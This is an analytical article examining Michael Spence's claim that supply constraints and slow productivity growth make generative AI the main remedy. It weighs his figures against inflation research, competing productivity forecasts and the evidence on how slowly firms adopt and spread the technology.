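# Michael Spence on generative AI as a remedy for supply constraints and slow productivity

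## Why Spence says the world economy is short of supply

The economist Michael Spence argues that the world economy has reached limits on what it can produce. In his account, growth in the decades before the pandemic depended mainly on how much people and firms wanted to buy, but it now depends on the supply of workers and productive capacity. He regards generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code on request) as the best chance of easing these limits. He has made the argument about supply since 2022 in newspaper columns, articles, interviews and a book.

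Spence won the Nobel prize in economics in 2001 with George Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz. The prize recognized work on information asymmetry, where one side of a market knows more than the other, and on market signaling, according to MBZUAI's *Nobel Laureate Michael Spence on how AI is redefining the global economy* (2025), a lecture notice from an AI university in Abu Dhabi. He later turned to economic growth, chaired the Commission on Growth and Development and wrote *The Next Convergence*. He is also a senior adviser to the investment firm General Atlantic and chairs its Global Growth Institute, according to the biography in Financial Nigeria's *Michael Spence on industrial policy, AI, growth models, and more*, a reprint of an October 2023 interview with the opinion publisher Project Syndicate. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, a Straits Times column, adds that Spence advises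 major investment firms and Google. James Manyika, his co-author on AI, works at Google, which sells AI. General Atlantic has itself published the same diagnosis in *The Post-Pandemic Global Economy*, which lists seven lasting trends that shift supply.

### Supply elasticity, with an example

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when prices rise by one percent. When supply elasticity is high, producers have idle machines or can hire easily, so they can meet extra demand at little extra cost. Growth is then demand-constrained, meaning it depends on how much people and firms want to buy. When supply elasticity is low, growth is supply-constrained. The economy already produces about as much as it can, so extra demand mostly raises prices.

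To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that people want to buy 4 percent more than before at the old prices, and that the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent) is 1. If prices rise by p percent, purchases rise by 4 − p percent. Producers with a supply elasticity of e raise output by e × p percent. Purchases and output have to match, so p = 4 / (1 + e).

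- With a supply elasticity of 3, prices rise by 1 percent and output by 3 percent.
- With a supply elasticity of 1/3, prices rise by 3 percent and output by 1 percent.

The same arithmetic explains why Spence ties supply to interest rates. A central bank that will accept a price rise of 1 percent can let demand grow by 4 percent when supply elasticity is 3, but by only about 1.3 percent when it is 1/3. At the lower elasticity, the bank has to restrain demand more, which it does with a higher real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation).

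### The causes on Spence's list

*Regime change in the global economy* (Spence, 2022) applies W. Arthur Lewis's model of developing countries to the whole world. Spence explained the model that year on an Institute for New Economic Thinking podcast. In his account, a poor country starts with surplus workers in farming and other traditional work, where they add little to output. When export factories open in the cities, these workers move to them and output rises. Wages rise slowly because many others would gladly take the same jobs. The country reaches the Lewis turning point when the surplus runs out, and from then on it has to grow by raising productivity in all its industries.

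Spence puts China well past that point and thinks the world as a whole is near it. For decades, emerging economies kept adding cheap factories and workers, so new capacity met rising demand for manufactured goods and prices barely changed. On the podcast, he called this an important part of the explanation for low inflation, but not all of it. The unused capacity has since shrunk, while tens of millions of people have joined the middle class and begun to buy more. The column described the change as irreversible.

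Spence's fullest short account of the diagnosis is *Secular Inflation*, an October 2022 column that the Council on Foreign Relations republished ("secular" means lasting rather than cyclical). In it, he named several causes besides the decline of cheap capacity.

Populations are aging in countries that produce more than 75 percent of world output. Retirees stop working but keep consuming, so the supply of labor falls without a comparable fall in demand.

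Large service sectors cannot find enough workers. Health care employs about 20 million people in the United States and education about 14 million, and Spence wrote that poor conditions and low pay had persisted in both after the pandemic. He expected pay in these sectors to rise until the jobs were filled, which raises the real cost of the services. Writing in Foreign Affairs (2023), Manyika and Spence also described shortages in government, traditional retail, hospitality and construction.

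Supply chains now cost more than they would if they were built only for efficiency, because companies and governments are also making them safer. Companies add suppliers in other countries, and governments use tariffs, subsidies and bans to move production toward allies. In *AI's Promise for the Global Economy*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Spence (2024) gave the example of Apple, which was moving more of its manufacturing to India. India by then produced 15 percent of iPhones.

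Public debt is a less direct cause. In the IMF article, Spence put sovereign debt at more than 100 percent of annual output worldwide, 120 percent in the United States and 88.6 percent in Europe. When interest rates rise, governments spend more on interest and have less left for investment that would expand supply.

Finally, Manyika and Spence wrote that the energy transition needs about $3 trillion of additional investment a year for three decades, a figure they attributed to the International Energy Agency. Spence expected governments and firms to borrow much of the money, so the spending would add to demand in an economy already short of supply.

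These causes work in different ways, though Spence tends to treat them as one. The decline of cheap capacity and the shortage of workers lower supply elasticity. Costlier supply chains raise the price of any given level of output, although a firm with several suppliers may respond better when one fails. The energy transition adds to demand for many years before it lowers costs. The causes are also likely to last for different lengths of time, because a government can repeal a tariff within a day but no policy will reverse population aging by 2035.

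In *Secular Inflation*, Spence also wrote that where a few large firms face little competition, they can pass higher costs on to customers and have less reason to look for productivity gains. AI was a small part of his argument at this stage. In *The supply side fight against inflation*, Spence (2022) mentioned AI tools for screening luggage and reading medical images, alongside simpler regulation and easier trade.

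Spence made the argument at book length in 2023 in *Permacrisis: A Plan to Fix a Fractured World*, written with Gordon Brown, the former British prime minister, and the economist Mohamed El-Erian, with Reid Lidow. The book covers growth, economic management, and global governance, and refers to "trends that have reduced the supply elasticity of the global system". In the interview about the book, Spence said that the world economy was supply-constrained for the first time in two to three decades. His dating is loose, since *The Global Economy in the Next Generation* (Spence, 2023), the slides for a talk he gave that May, puts the demand-constrained period at more than forty years.

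The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gave an account similar to Spence's in a speech that World Commerce Review reprinted. It said favorable supply kept inflation low for decades, so central banks had less need to raise rates when economies were expanding.

### How far US productivity growth fell

Weak productivity growth makes every other item on the list worse. Output growth roughly equals labor productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. If hours shrink by 0.5 percent a year, output still grows by about 1.2 percent when productivity rises by 1.68 percent, but falls slightly when productivity rises by only 0.38 percent.

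Those two productivity rates are Spence's own figures for the United States. He has published two sets, which cover different periods.

| Annual US productivity growth | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs: whole economy | 1.73% (decade before the financial crisis) | 0.53% (decade before the pandemic) |
| Foreign Affairs: large service sectors | not given | 0.16% (before the pandemic) |
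| Spence, IMF article: whole economy | 1.68% (1998–2007) | 0.38% (2010–2019) |
| Spence, IMF article: tradable sectors | 4.27% | 1.23% |
| Spence, IMF article: non-tradable services | 0.73% | about zero |

Tradable sectors, such as manufacturing, compete across borders. Non-tradable sectors, such as hospitality, construction and most health care, serve local customers. Productivity growth fell by more percentage points in the tradable sectors, but it was still well above zero in the later period. Those sectors employ less than a quarter of American workers, however, and productivity had stopped growing in the non-tradable services where most people work.

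Other measures show a milder slowdown. Syverson (2026), in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, puts growth in US output per hour at about 1.5 percent a year through the 2010s, roughly half its earlier rate. That is about three times Spence's 0.53 percent and four times the 0.38 percent. Part of the gap may arise because Spence's 2023 slides divide output by the number of workers rather than by hours, but this seems unlikely to account for a full percentage point a year. The slowdown itself is not in doubt, but a reader who takes Spence's figures as standard will think US productivity growth was closer to zero than it was.

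### Lasting constraints or passing shocks

Dao, Leigh and Mishra (2024) offered a serious alternative to Spence's account of recent inflation. In *Inflation's Rise and Fall*, published in the same September 2024 issue of the IMF's magazine, they argued that energy and supply shocks, and then their reversal, account for most of the rise and fall of inflation after 2020.

Dao, Gourinchas and colleagues (2024) give the full method in a longer paper, *Understanding the International Rise and Fall of Inflation Since 2020*, which studies 21 advanced and emerging economies. They split each country's inflation into core inflation and "headline shocks", the gap between overall inflation and core. They measured core by the weighted median price change, which leaves out extreme moves in single industries. They related the shocks to energy, food and shipping prices. They explained core inflation by long-term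 expectations, by how tight the economy was (unemployment, output and job vacancies) and by how far earlier shocks had passed into wages and other costs.

In the median economy, inflation rose from 0.7 percent in December 2020 to 8.6 percent in August 2022 and had fallen to 3.1 percent by March 2024. Energy prices explained the shocks better than any other variable in 17 of the 21 countries, and tight labor markets contributed little on average. In the United States, the main exception, the cooling of the broader economy accounted for about half of the fall in inflation after February 2023.

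In the 2023 interview, Spence argued that the pandemic blockages had cleared but the long-term trends remained, and that this forced central banks into the sharpest rate rises in thirty years. But aging and the loss of low-cost capacity work over decades, so they cannot by themselves explain a surge in inflation that came and mostly went within about three years. Spence moved some way toward this view in a February 2024 column carried by Diplomatic Courier, in which he acknowledged that some of the disruptions had eased quickly.

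But the IMF work does not show that supply elasticity is unchanged. In an economy with little spare capacity, a jump in energy prices may spread further into other prices, and the method would still attribute that spread to the energy shock. Median inflation was also still above its 2017 to 2019 level of 2.0 percent when the sample ended in March 2024. Slow trends should appear mainly in the levels at which inflation and interest rates settle after the shocks have passed, so later years are a better test.

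### Inflation, labor and interest rates in 2025 and 2026

Spence has kept to his forecast of high real interest rates. At the Asian Monetary Policy Forum in May 2026, he said the supply side still seemed to point to an extended period of them, though he acknowledged that this might be controversial (Tan, *AI's impact on jobs won't be clear-cut, says Nobel laureate Michael Spence*, The Edge Singapore). This was his biggest worry, because government and other debts were high and rising, but he also called the world economy resilient.

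Long-term interest rates have risen, as Spence expected. The US government sells bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield is a market measure of the real interest rate. The ten-year yield rose from 1.843 percent at a November 2025 auction, according to TipsWatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025), to 2.50 percent at the July 2026 auction, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026). The thirty-year yield reached 2.973 percent in August 2026, the highest at auction in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The Treasury sold no thirty-year TIPS between late 2001 and early 2010, so that comparison leaves out those years.

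The cause of the rise is harder to establish. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) charts big jumps in these yields after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and again after the start of the US war with Iran. The jumps look like effects of those shocks, but the chart could also support Spence's view, since he counts frequent shocks and trade barriers among his lasting conditions. It is difficult to tell whether repeated shocks are a trend or will pass, at least until several years go by without major ones.

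Spence's argument requires aging and slow productivity growth to push real interest rates up, but economists have often cited both as reasons why rates fell after the 1980s. People save more as retirement approaches, and slow productivity growth lowers the return on new investment. Rates could rise if retirees spending their savings come to outweigh workers still building theirs, but Spence mostly asserts this effect without demonstrating it.

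Andy Cates, an economist at the data firm Haver Analytics, takes a position close to Spence's. In *The age of abundance is over* (2026), he used a method from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco to split US core inflation into demand-driven and supply-driven parts. He attributed around one percentage point to demand, and almost all of the excess over the 2 percent target to supply. He also pointed to heavy borrowing for AI, defense and the energy transition while the pool of savings is shrinking, which would raise real interest rates even if goods were plentiful.

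Several of the supply problems Cates cites are recent government decisions, such as a 50 percent tariff on Canadian goods and the withdrawal of work permits from more than a million people in the United States. Cates's comparison of the G10 group of advanced economies also fits Spence's account poorly, because core inflation there was close to target, in no case much above 2.5 percent. If aging and the end of cheap capacity were the main source of inflation, it should be more evenly high across these countries, which share both conditions.

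American inflation has since risen further. Prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026 on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, and 3.3 percent without food and energy, a three-year high, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Some policymakers think the effects of tariffs and supply shocks are temporary, while others fear they have begun to spread. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter. Spence's 2024 article described lasting inflation together with subdued growth, but in late 2026 the United States had only the inflation.

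There is also little sign of a general labor shortage. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, against a forecast of 65,000 (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). The Federal Reserve's statement that month described job gains as keeping pace with the workforce and productivity growth as strong (quoted in Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*). These national totals can hide shortages in particular sectors, so hospitals and builders may still struggle to hire.

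Spence made one forecast precise enough to check. In the February 2024 column he wrote that a real interest rate below 0.75 percent would probably lead back to high inflation. He defined the real rate as the Federal Reserve's policy rate minus inflation, and it was then about 2 percent. In November 2026 the policy rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent. Subtracting inflation of 3.8 percent leaves a real rate close to zero, and subtracting core inflation leaves at most 0.7 percent. So the rate is below his threshold and inflation is high, as he predicted. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a war or a tariff that raises inflation automatically lowers the real rate too. The low rate may therefore be a result of the inflation instead of its cause.

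## How generative AI would raise output, and by how much

AI moved to the center of Spence's argument within about a year. In his July 2022 column, which Diplomatic Courier reprinted, AI was still a minor item among several supply-side measures. ChatGPT came out that November. By August 2023, in his Project Syndicate column "AI and the Productivity Imperative", he treated AI as the main remedy. Manyika and Spence made the case at greater length that year in their Foreign Affairs article "The Coming AI Economic Revolution". They argued that without a powerful new source of productivity, slow growth and high interest rates would continue and the clean energy transition would be close to impossible.

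### Why Spence calls AI a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that nearly every sector can use and that prompts further inventions. Earlier AI worked best in a narrow field, such as recognizing speech or objects. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, can move from law to poetry to computer code without an instruction to switch. People can use them in ordinary language. Spence noted in the Diplomatic Courier reprint of the August 2023 column that ChatGPT reportedly attracted 100 million users in two months. Other companies can add their own data and training to the models to make a tool for one purpose, such as drafting medical reports.

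Manyika and Spence contrasted generative AI with earlier computers, which took over work that programmers could reduce to exact instructions, such as bookkeeping and filing. Those computers had little effect on medicine, law or consulting, where much of the value comes from expertise.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) add the requirement that the core technology must keep improving. They think AI appears to meet it, and cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year.

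In his IMF article, Spence wrote that only a general-purpose technology can raise productivity across a whole economy. The general point is sound, because a tool that halves costs in an industry with 1 percent of national output saves the economy just 0.5 percent of output, once. But "only" is a little too strong, since many separate inventions could add up to a large gain if they arrived at about the same time.

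### More output or fewer hours

Productivity rises when a firm makes more with the same workers or the same amount with fewer. Manyika and Spence wanted the gain to come mainly as higher value added, the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. GDP measures value added, so it does not grow if firms only cut labor.

Manyika and Spence cited estimates that doctors spend about a third of their time writing reports, and that AI could cut that time by up to 80 percent. An 80 percent cut would free about 27 percent of a doctor's working hours. A doctor who spent all of those hours on patients would have 40 percent more time for them, which would add supply where care is short. If a hospital instead treated the same patients with fewer doctors, its productivity would rise just as much, but nobody would get more care.

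However, the condition is stricter than Spence's argument requires. In an economy short of workers, people who leave one employer can add to output at another. Hours no longer needed in banking could go to nursing homes, for example, as long as the workers can make the move.

### The customer-service study

Spence's main evidence is a study of customer-service agents, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). Its first version found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 14 percent on average, and by 34 percent among novices.

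The agents, most of them working from the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to follow each chat and suggest replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Most agents who got the tool received it between the fall of 2020 and the following winter. There were only two trainers, so members of the same team started at different times.

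Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences in timing to compare the change in each agent's output after the tool arrived with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it. They also allowed for the improvement that comes with experience. The data covered 3 million chats, including 1.2 million by the 1,636 agents who had the tool.

Agents who later got the assistant were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got it. Adjusting for differences between individual agents and their experience lowers the estimated gain from 24 percent to 15 percent. Managers decided who got the assistant first, so most of the evidence does not come from a randomized experiment. A randomized pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group.

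The final version, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, covers 5,172 agents instead of 5,179 and puts the average gain at 15 percent. A November 2024 draft puts the gain for less skilled and less experienced agents at 30 percent. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Manyika and Spence had overstated the effect by writing that everyone with the assistant became more productive.

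Spence also wrote that the tool learned from audio recordings of customer-service interactions. This appears to be a mistake, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a chat service, and the developers trained the tool on text conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The error does not affect the 14 percent figure, but it makes the tool seem closer to spoken work, such as nursing or hotel reception, than it was.

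A more serious limit is that the study covers one kind of work at one company and used a model that is now several generations old. A newer study, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found gains in the same kind of work. In its randomized test at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, agents with an AI assistant identified problems faster, finished chats sooner and received higher customer ratings.

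### From one task to the whole economy

Economists often use a simple formula to get from single tasks to the whole economy. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, applied it to AI that year:

gain in total factor productivity = share of output that AI affects × average cost saving on that output

Total factor productivity is output relative to labor and capital combined. A 14 percent saving raises total factor productivity by 0.7 percent if it applies to 5 percent of output, and by 5.6 percent if it applies to 40 percent. Both are one-time gains, so growth returns to its old rate once AI has spread. To raise annual productivity growth by one percentage point for a decade, a 14 percent saving would have to apply to about 70 percent of output.

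Most of the disagreement is about the numbers that go into this formula. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs side by side. Both estimates split the share of output into two parts and multiply the saving in labor costs by labor's share of total costs.

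| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

AI affects 4.6 percent of output in Acemoglu's estimate and 30 percent in Aghion and Bunel's, which accounts for most of the gap. The total cost savings are much closer, at 14.4 and 22.8 percent. (Acemoglu's 14.4 percent resembles the 14 percent from the customer-service study only by coincidence, because that study measured output per hour and not total costs.)

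Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from research that classified tasks one by one, and Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The estimates also depend on how exposure is defined. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) started from task research by the same lead author as Acemoglu's source, but found that 42 percent of jobs are exposed. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

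The share of tasks where AI is profitable depends on its price. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent, and their formula would give 1.1 points a year. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that model efficiency is now improving faster than either of these rates. But firms also pay to fit AI into their work, and those costs may fall much more slowly.

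Both estimates use the customer-service study. Acemoglu averaged its 14 percent gain with a 40 percent gain from a study of writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel used 25 percent for customer service, because the study's first version seemed to show the gain growing over several months, and they added a programming study with a gain of 56 percent. In the customer-service study's 2024 draft, the gain rises only slightly after the first month. Using 15 percent instead of 25 would lower Aghion and Bunel's result from 0.68 to about 0.63 percentage points a year.

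Both economists updated their positions in 2026. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, slides for a May talk at the World Bank, Acemoglu (2026) wrote that the 14.4 percent saving applied to early generative AI and that savings are probably larger now. A month later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, a Fortune interview, that Acemoglu still expected a total gain of only about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with AI profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. The two statements are compatible, because even if the saving doubled, the total would be only about 1.3 percent if the share of output stayed at 4.6 percent. Acemoglu's main claim is that AI will not spread to the harder tasks that make up most work. He told Fortune that very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do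 nearly any mental task.

Philippe Aghion, also a Nobel laureate, has raised his estimate. At a conference in September 2026, he called 0.68 points a lower bound and added at least 0.4 points for AI's help in producing new ideas, for a total of 1.08 points a year, according to Chen (2026) in *诺奖得主阿吉翁* ("Nobel laureate Aghion"), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The extra 0.4 is harder to check than the rest, and Aghion and Bunel had written two years earlier that this effect was difficult to quantify. AI has since become much more useful in research, but discoveries still have to be turned into products before they raise output.

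McKinsey estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add more than $4 trillion a year, on top of $11 trillion from other AI and automation. World output was then about $105 trillion, so generative AI would raise each year's output about 4 percent above what it would otherwise be, rather than add 4 percentage points to annual growth. Manyika and Spence cited the figure but warned that, at least in the near term, results would probably fall short of such projections. Gardels writes in *AI Is The Way Out Of Low Growth And Inflation*, a commentary on *Permacrisis*, that Goldman Sachs predicted a 7 percent rise in world output over a decade.

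Other estimates fall between Acemoglu's and much higher ones. Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in countries such as the United States, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan, according to SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*. In 2026 scenarios for the AI company Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues got total factor productivity gains of 0.7, 3.1 or 13.4 percent over six years, depending on the inputs. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas consider economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely.

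In the IMF article, Spence gave no estimate of his own and described McKinsey's as consistent with his view. His argument depends on a gain near the upper end of the estimates. By his figures, US productivity growth fell by 1.3 percentage points between 1998–2007 and 2010–2019. Aghion's 1.08 points would make up most of that loss, while Acemoglu's 0.07 would make up about a twentieth. Labor productivity would rise somewhat more than these figures, because firms would also invest more. Acemoglu's inputs now look too low, since models have become cheaper and far more capable since 2024. But better models do not resolve his doubts about harder tasks, which concern how firms use AI in practice.

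### Inflation, interest rates and the cost of building AI

Spence expects higher productivity to ease the other problems on his list. In the previous section's example, demand grew by 4 percent, supply elasticity was 1/3 and prices rose by 3 percent. If AI lets producers supply 2 percent more at the old prices, prices rise by 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent, and output rises by 2.5 percent instead of 1 percent. A central bank then has less inflation to fight. But supply is no more elastic than before, so the relief lasts only while productivity keeps rising faster than it otherwise would.

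Spence also wrote that AI could lower real interest rates over time. This would make the energy transition cheaper. If governments and firms borrowed the whole $3 trillion a year it needs, a rate one percentage point lower would save them $30 billion a year on the first year's borrowing. After ten years, the saving would be $300 billion a year.

But this part of the argument is doubtful. Faster productivity growth makes new investment more profitable, so firms want to borrow more. People who expect higher incomes may also save less. Both effects push real interest rates up, so Spence could be wrong about interest rates even if he is right about inflation.

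His point about aging is stronger. If a country goes from 3 workers per retiree to 2.5, and workers and retirees each consume the same amount, consumption per person falls by almost 5 percent unless each worker produces 5 percent more. Aghion and Bunel's gain of 6.8 percent would cover this, but Acemoglu's would be far too small.

Before any of these benefits arrive, companies have to build data centers, which use capital, electricity and chips that other industries also need. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, based on company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is about a quarter of the extra annual investment the energy transition needs. The market research firm IDC says supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, and it expects the average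 smartphone price to rise about 29 percent this year, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

Carollo and colleagues found that the AI boom has raised the prices of memory chips and other data-center inputs. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. Together these increases raised overall US inflation. AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. So in 2026 AI was probably making the supply shortage worse. Carollo and colleagues still expect large and lasting productivity gains, which they note could reduce inflation later.

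In the IMF article, Spence mentioned AI's growing demand for electricity and computing power only as an obstacle to building better models, not as a further demand on an economy he considers short of supply. How much this extra demand matters depends on the size of the eventual gain. In a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of about $200 billion a year at the end of the decade, and Aghion and Bunel's implies about $2 trillion. The four companies' spending in 2026 alone is more than three times Acemoglu's figure, although some of their data centers are abroad or serve foreign customers.

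### What the extra output is for

Diane Coyle, an economist at the University of Cambridge, complained in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that almost all economic studies of AI look at its potential to raise productivity, and that few consider what the higher productivity will be for. She argued that growth comes from meeting people's needs, so it depends on what they value as well as on what the technology can do. She also pointed out that a technology's share of the economy tends to shrink as it becomes cheap. Electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent, though the economy could not do without either.

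Her point exposes a weakness in the formula, which uses today's shares of output. If AI makes legal documents very cheap and people want only a few more of them, legal work will become a smaller part of the economy, and further savings there will add little to growth.

Spence has a partial answer, because he identifies shortages in health care, education, construction and other services that cannot find enough workers. But most of the evidence he and the forecasters use comes from customer support, writing and programming. By June 2026, according to Khanna, Spence thought the AI transformation might barely show up in economic statistics. If so, GDP figures will be a poor test of his 2023 requirement that the gains come as more output.

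## Why the gains take time and may not spread

Spence has never promised quick results from AI. His target date has stayed near 2030, but he has become more cautious about what he expects by then. In 2023, Manyika and Spence wrote that AI could become a leading driver of global prosperity "by the beginning of the next decade". A year later, in the IMF article, Spence wrote that meaningful effects on labor productivity might start to appear by the end of this decade, which he called just a guess based on current patterns of investment. This was a more cautious forecast, because an effect that only starts to appear in 2029 is unlikely to be leading the world economy by 2031. In *Interview With Michael Spence*, published in November 2024 by the Chinese finance think tank CF40, he expected slow growth for two or three years and perhaps until 2030. In June 2026, he told Khanna that businesses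 would adopt AI more slowly than enthusiasts expect.

In both 2024 and 2026, Spence cited Amara's law, a rule of thumb that people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. His example in 2026 was the internet, which went through a bubble but also produced Amazon and Google. The rule is not much help as a forecast because it does not specify how long the short run lasts, so any number of disappointing years would fit it. People also tend to remember the technologies that eventually succeeded and forget the ones that never did.

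### Why companies are slow to adopt AI

Spence told Khanna that the gains will take time because companies have to invent new business models, change entrenched behavior and build systems they are confident in. A hospital that wants AI to draft its medical reports, for example, has to connect the software to patient records, decide who checks each draft and settle who is responsible for mistakes. It then has to change its appointment schedule, or doctors will not see more patients in the hours they save.

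He added in the MBZUAI interview that a major invention leads to further inventions, which companies then have to examine and adopt. Early effects therefore show up in isolated companies and sectors, and large effects take many years.

Economic history supports him on this. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the Stanford economist Charles Jones said electricity and computers took decades to raise output because firms had to redesign their factories and organizations around them. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and neither invention moved it far from that path. Jones thinks growth might have slowed without them, and that AI may just be the next invention that keeps it going. That would be disappointing for Spence, who needs productivity growth to recover, not just hold steady.

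Spence expected science to benefit first because, he told CF40, researchers can start using a new tool without building a business model or retraining a workforce. He gave the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A Nobel laureate had told him that two million biologists were using it every day. If Spence is right, rapid progress in research is weak evidence of when output will rise elsewhere, because laboratories have less to reorganize than hospitals or builders do.

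### The diffusion condition

Diffusion is the spread of a technology across firms, sectors and countries. Spence regards it as the main condition for a productivity surge, since almost 80 percent of American workers are in service sectors outside manufacturing and trade. At the forum in May 2026, he asked whether AI would spread to construction, health care, traditional retail, hospitality and education. He said he could guarantee there would be no surge if the rollout was slow (Tan).

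Simple arithmetic supports his point. Suppose that technology and finance produce 15 percent of output, a round number for illustration. If AI added 4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in those two sectors, the national rate would rise by only 0.6 points. To make up the 1.3-point fall in US productivity growth that Spence cites, the two sectors alone would need almost 9 extra points of growth every year.

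Earlier digital tools spread unevenly. Manyika and Spence wrote that the technology and finance sectors adopted them faster than health care did, and that the leading firms in each sector pulled ahead of the rest, a gap the economist Dani Rodrik also pointed to in 2023. Small firms are at a particular disadvantage because they may not be able to afford the experiments that show where AI is worth using. In the IMF article, Spence concluded that if governments leave diffusion to the market, divergence is possible or even likely.

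He also warned there that Europe could fall behind the United States and China because the European Union spends too little on basic research, lacks computing power, and does not make full use of the size of its economy. AI costs a great deal to develop and little to supply to each extra customer, so companies need a large market, but national rules still divide Europe's markets for services and capital. Most of this explains why Europe builds less AI, but it explains less well why Europe would use less, since a Spanish hospital can buy an American model. Divided service markets may also limit use, because a firm that operates in one small country has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of reorganizing.

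Spence has become more hopeful about poorer countries. In 2023, he and Manyika warned that their access to AI might be slow and uneven. In *Why emerging economies are embracing artificial intelligence*, Spence (2025) argued that few countries can build the most powerful models but many can adapt existing ones. Adapting costs much less, and open-source models, many of them Chinese, are making it cheaper still. A country needs reliable electricity, affordable mobile internet and rules that let people share their data securely. Lenders could then use digital payment records to judge small businesses that have no credit history, and AI tutors could reach students who live far from a school.

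The column gives no measurements of these benefits. The customer-service study provides some support, since most of its agents worked in the Philippines, although for an American company. If Spence is right, higher productivity in emerging economies could also replace some of the cheap capacity whose decline he blames for inflation.

### Whether AI helps where workers are short

Many of the shortages on Spence's list are in physical work, which generative AI cannot do on its own. Manyika and Spence expected productivity gains to be concentrated in white-collar jobs, and wrote that a similar surge in industry would require major advances in robotics. In the 2024 interview with CF40, Spence said he thought robots that use language models could become assistants even in fairly unstructured places, but he described giving machines a human sense of space as a challenge that still lay ahead.

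The mismatch is worse in some sectors than in others. Government was on his list of sectors short of workers, and much of its work is paperwork that AI can already help with. In health care, AI can take over some of the reports, and the 2025 column suggests that it could also shorten the training of nurses, which would increase the number of nurses as well as the output of each one. But his evidence for shorter training again comes from customer service, which involves no physical care. The mismatch is worst in construction and hospitality, because AI can plan a building or take a hotel booking, but most workers in these sectors build, cook and clean.

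### Weak links

Jones (2026) models how much the lagging work matters. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the summer issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, argues that AI may well speed up economic growth, but that most of the gain will be delayed by "weak links", which are tasks that production cannot do without and that are hard to improve. People with desktop computers have access to 100 million times more transistors than people did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. Jones went on leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.

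In the simplest version, the economy has two kinds of task. Let A be the output of the tasks that AI can take over and B the output of the rest. If the two kinds start out equally important, total output is

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

The tasks in this formula are poor substitutes for each other, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. A, B and Y all start at 1.

- If AI raises A to 10, total output rises to 1.82.
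- If AI makes A unlimited, total output rises to 2 and stops there.
- If A and B both double, total output also rises to 2.

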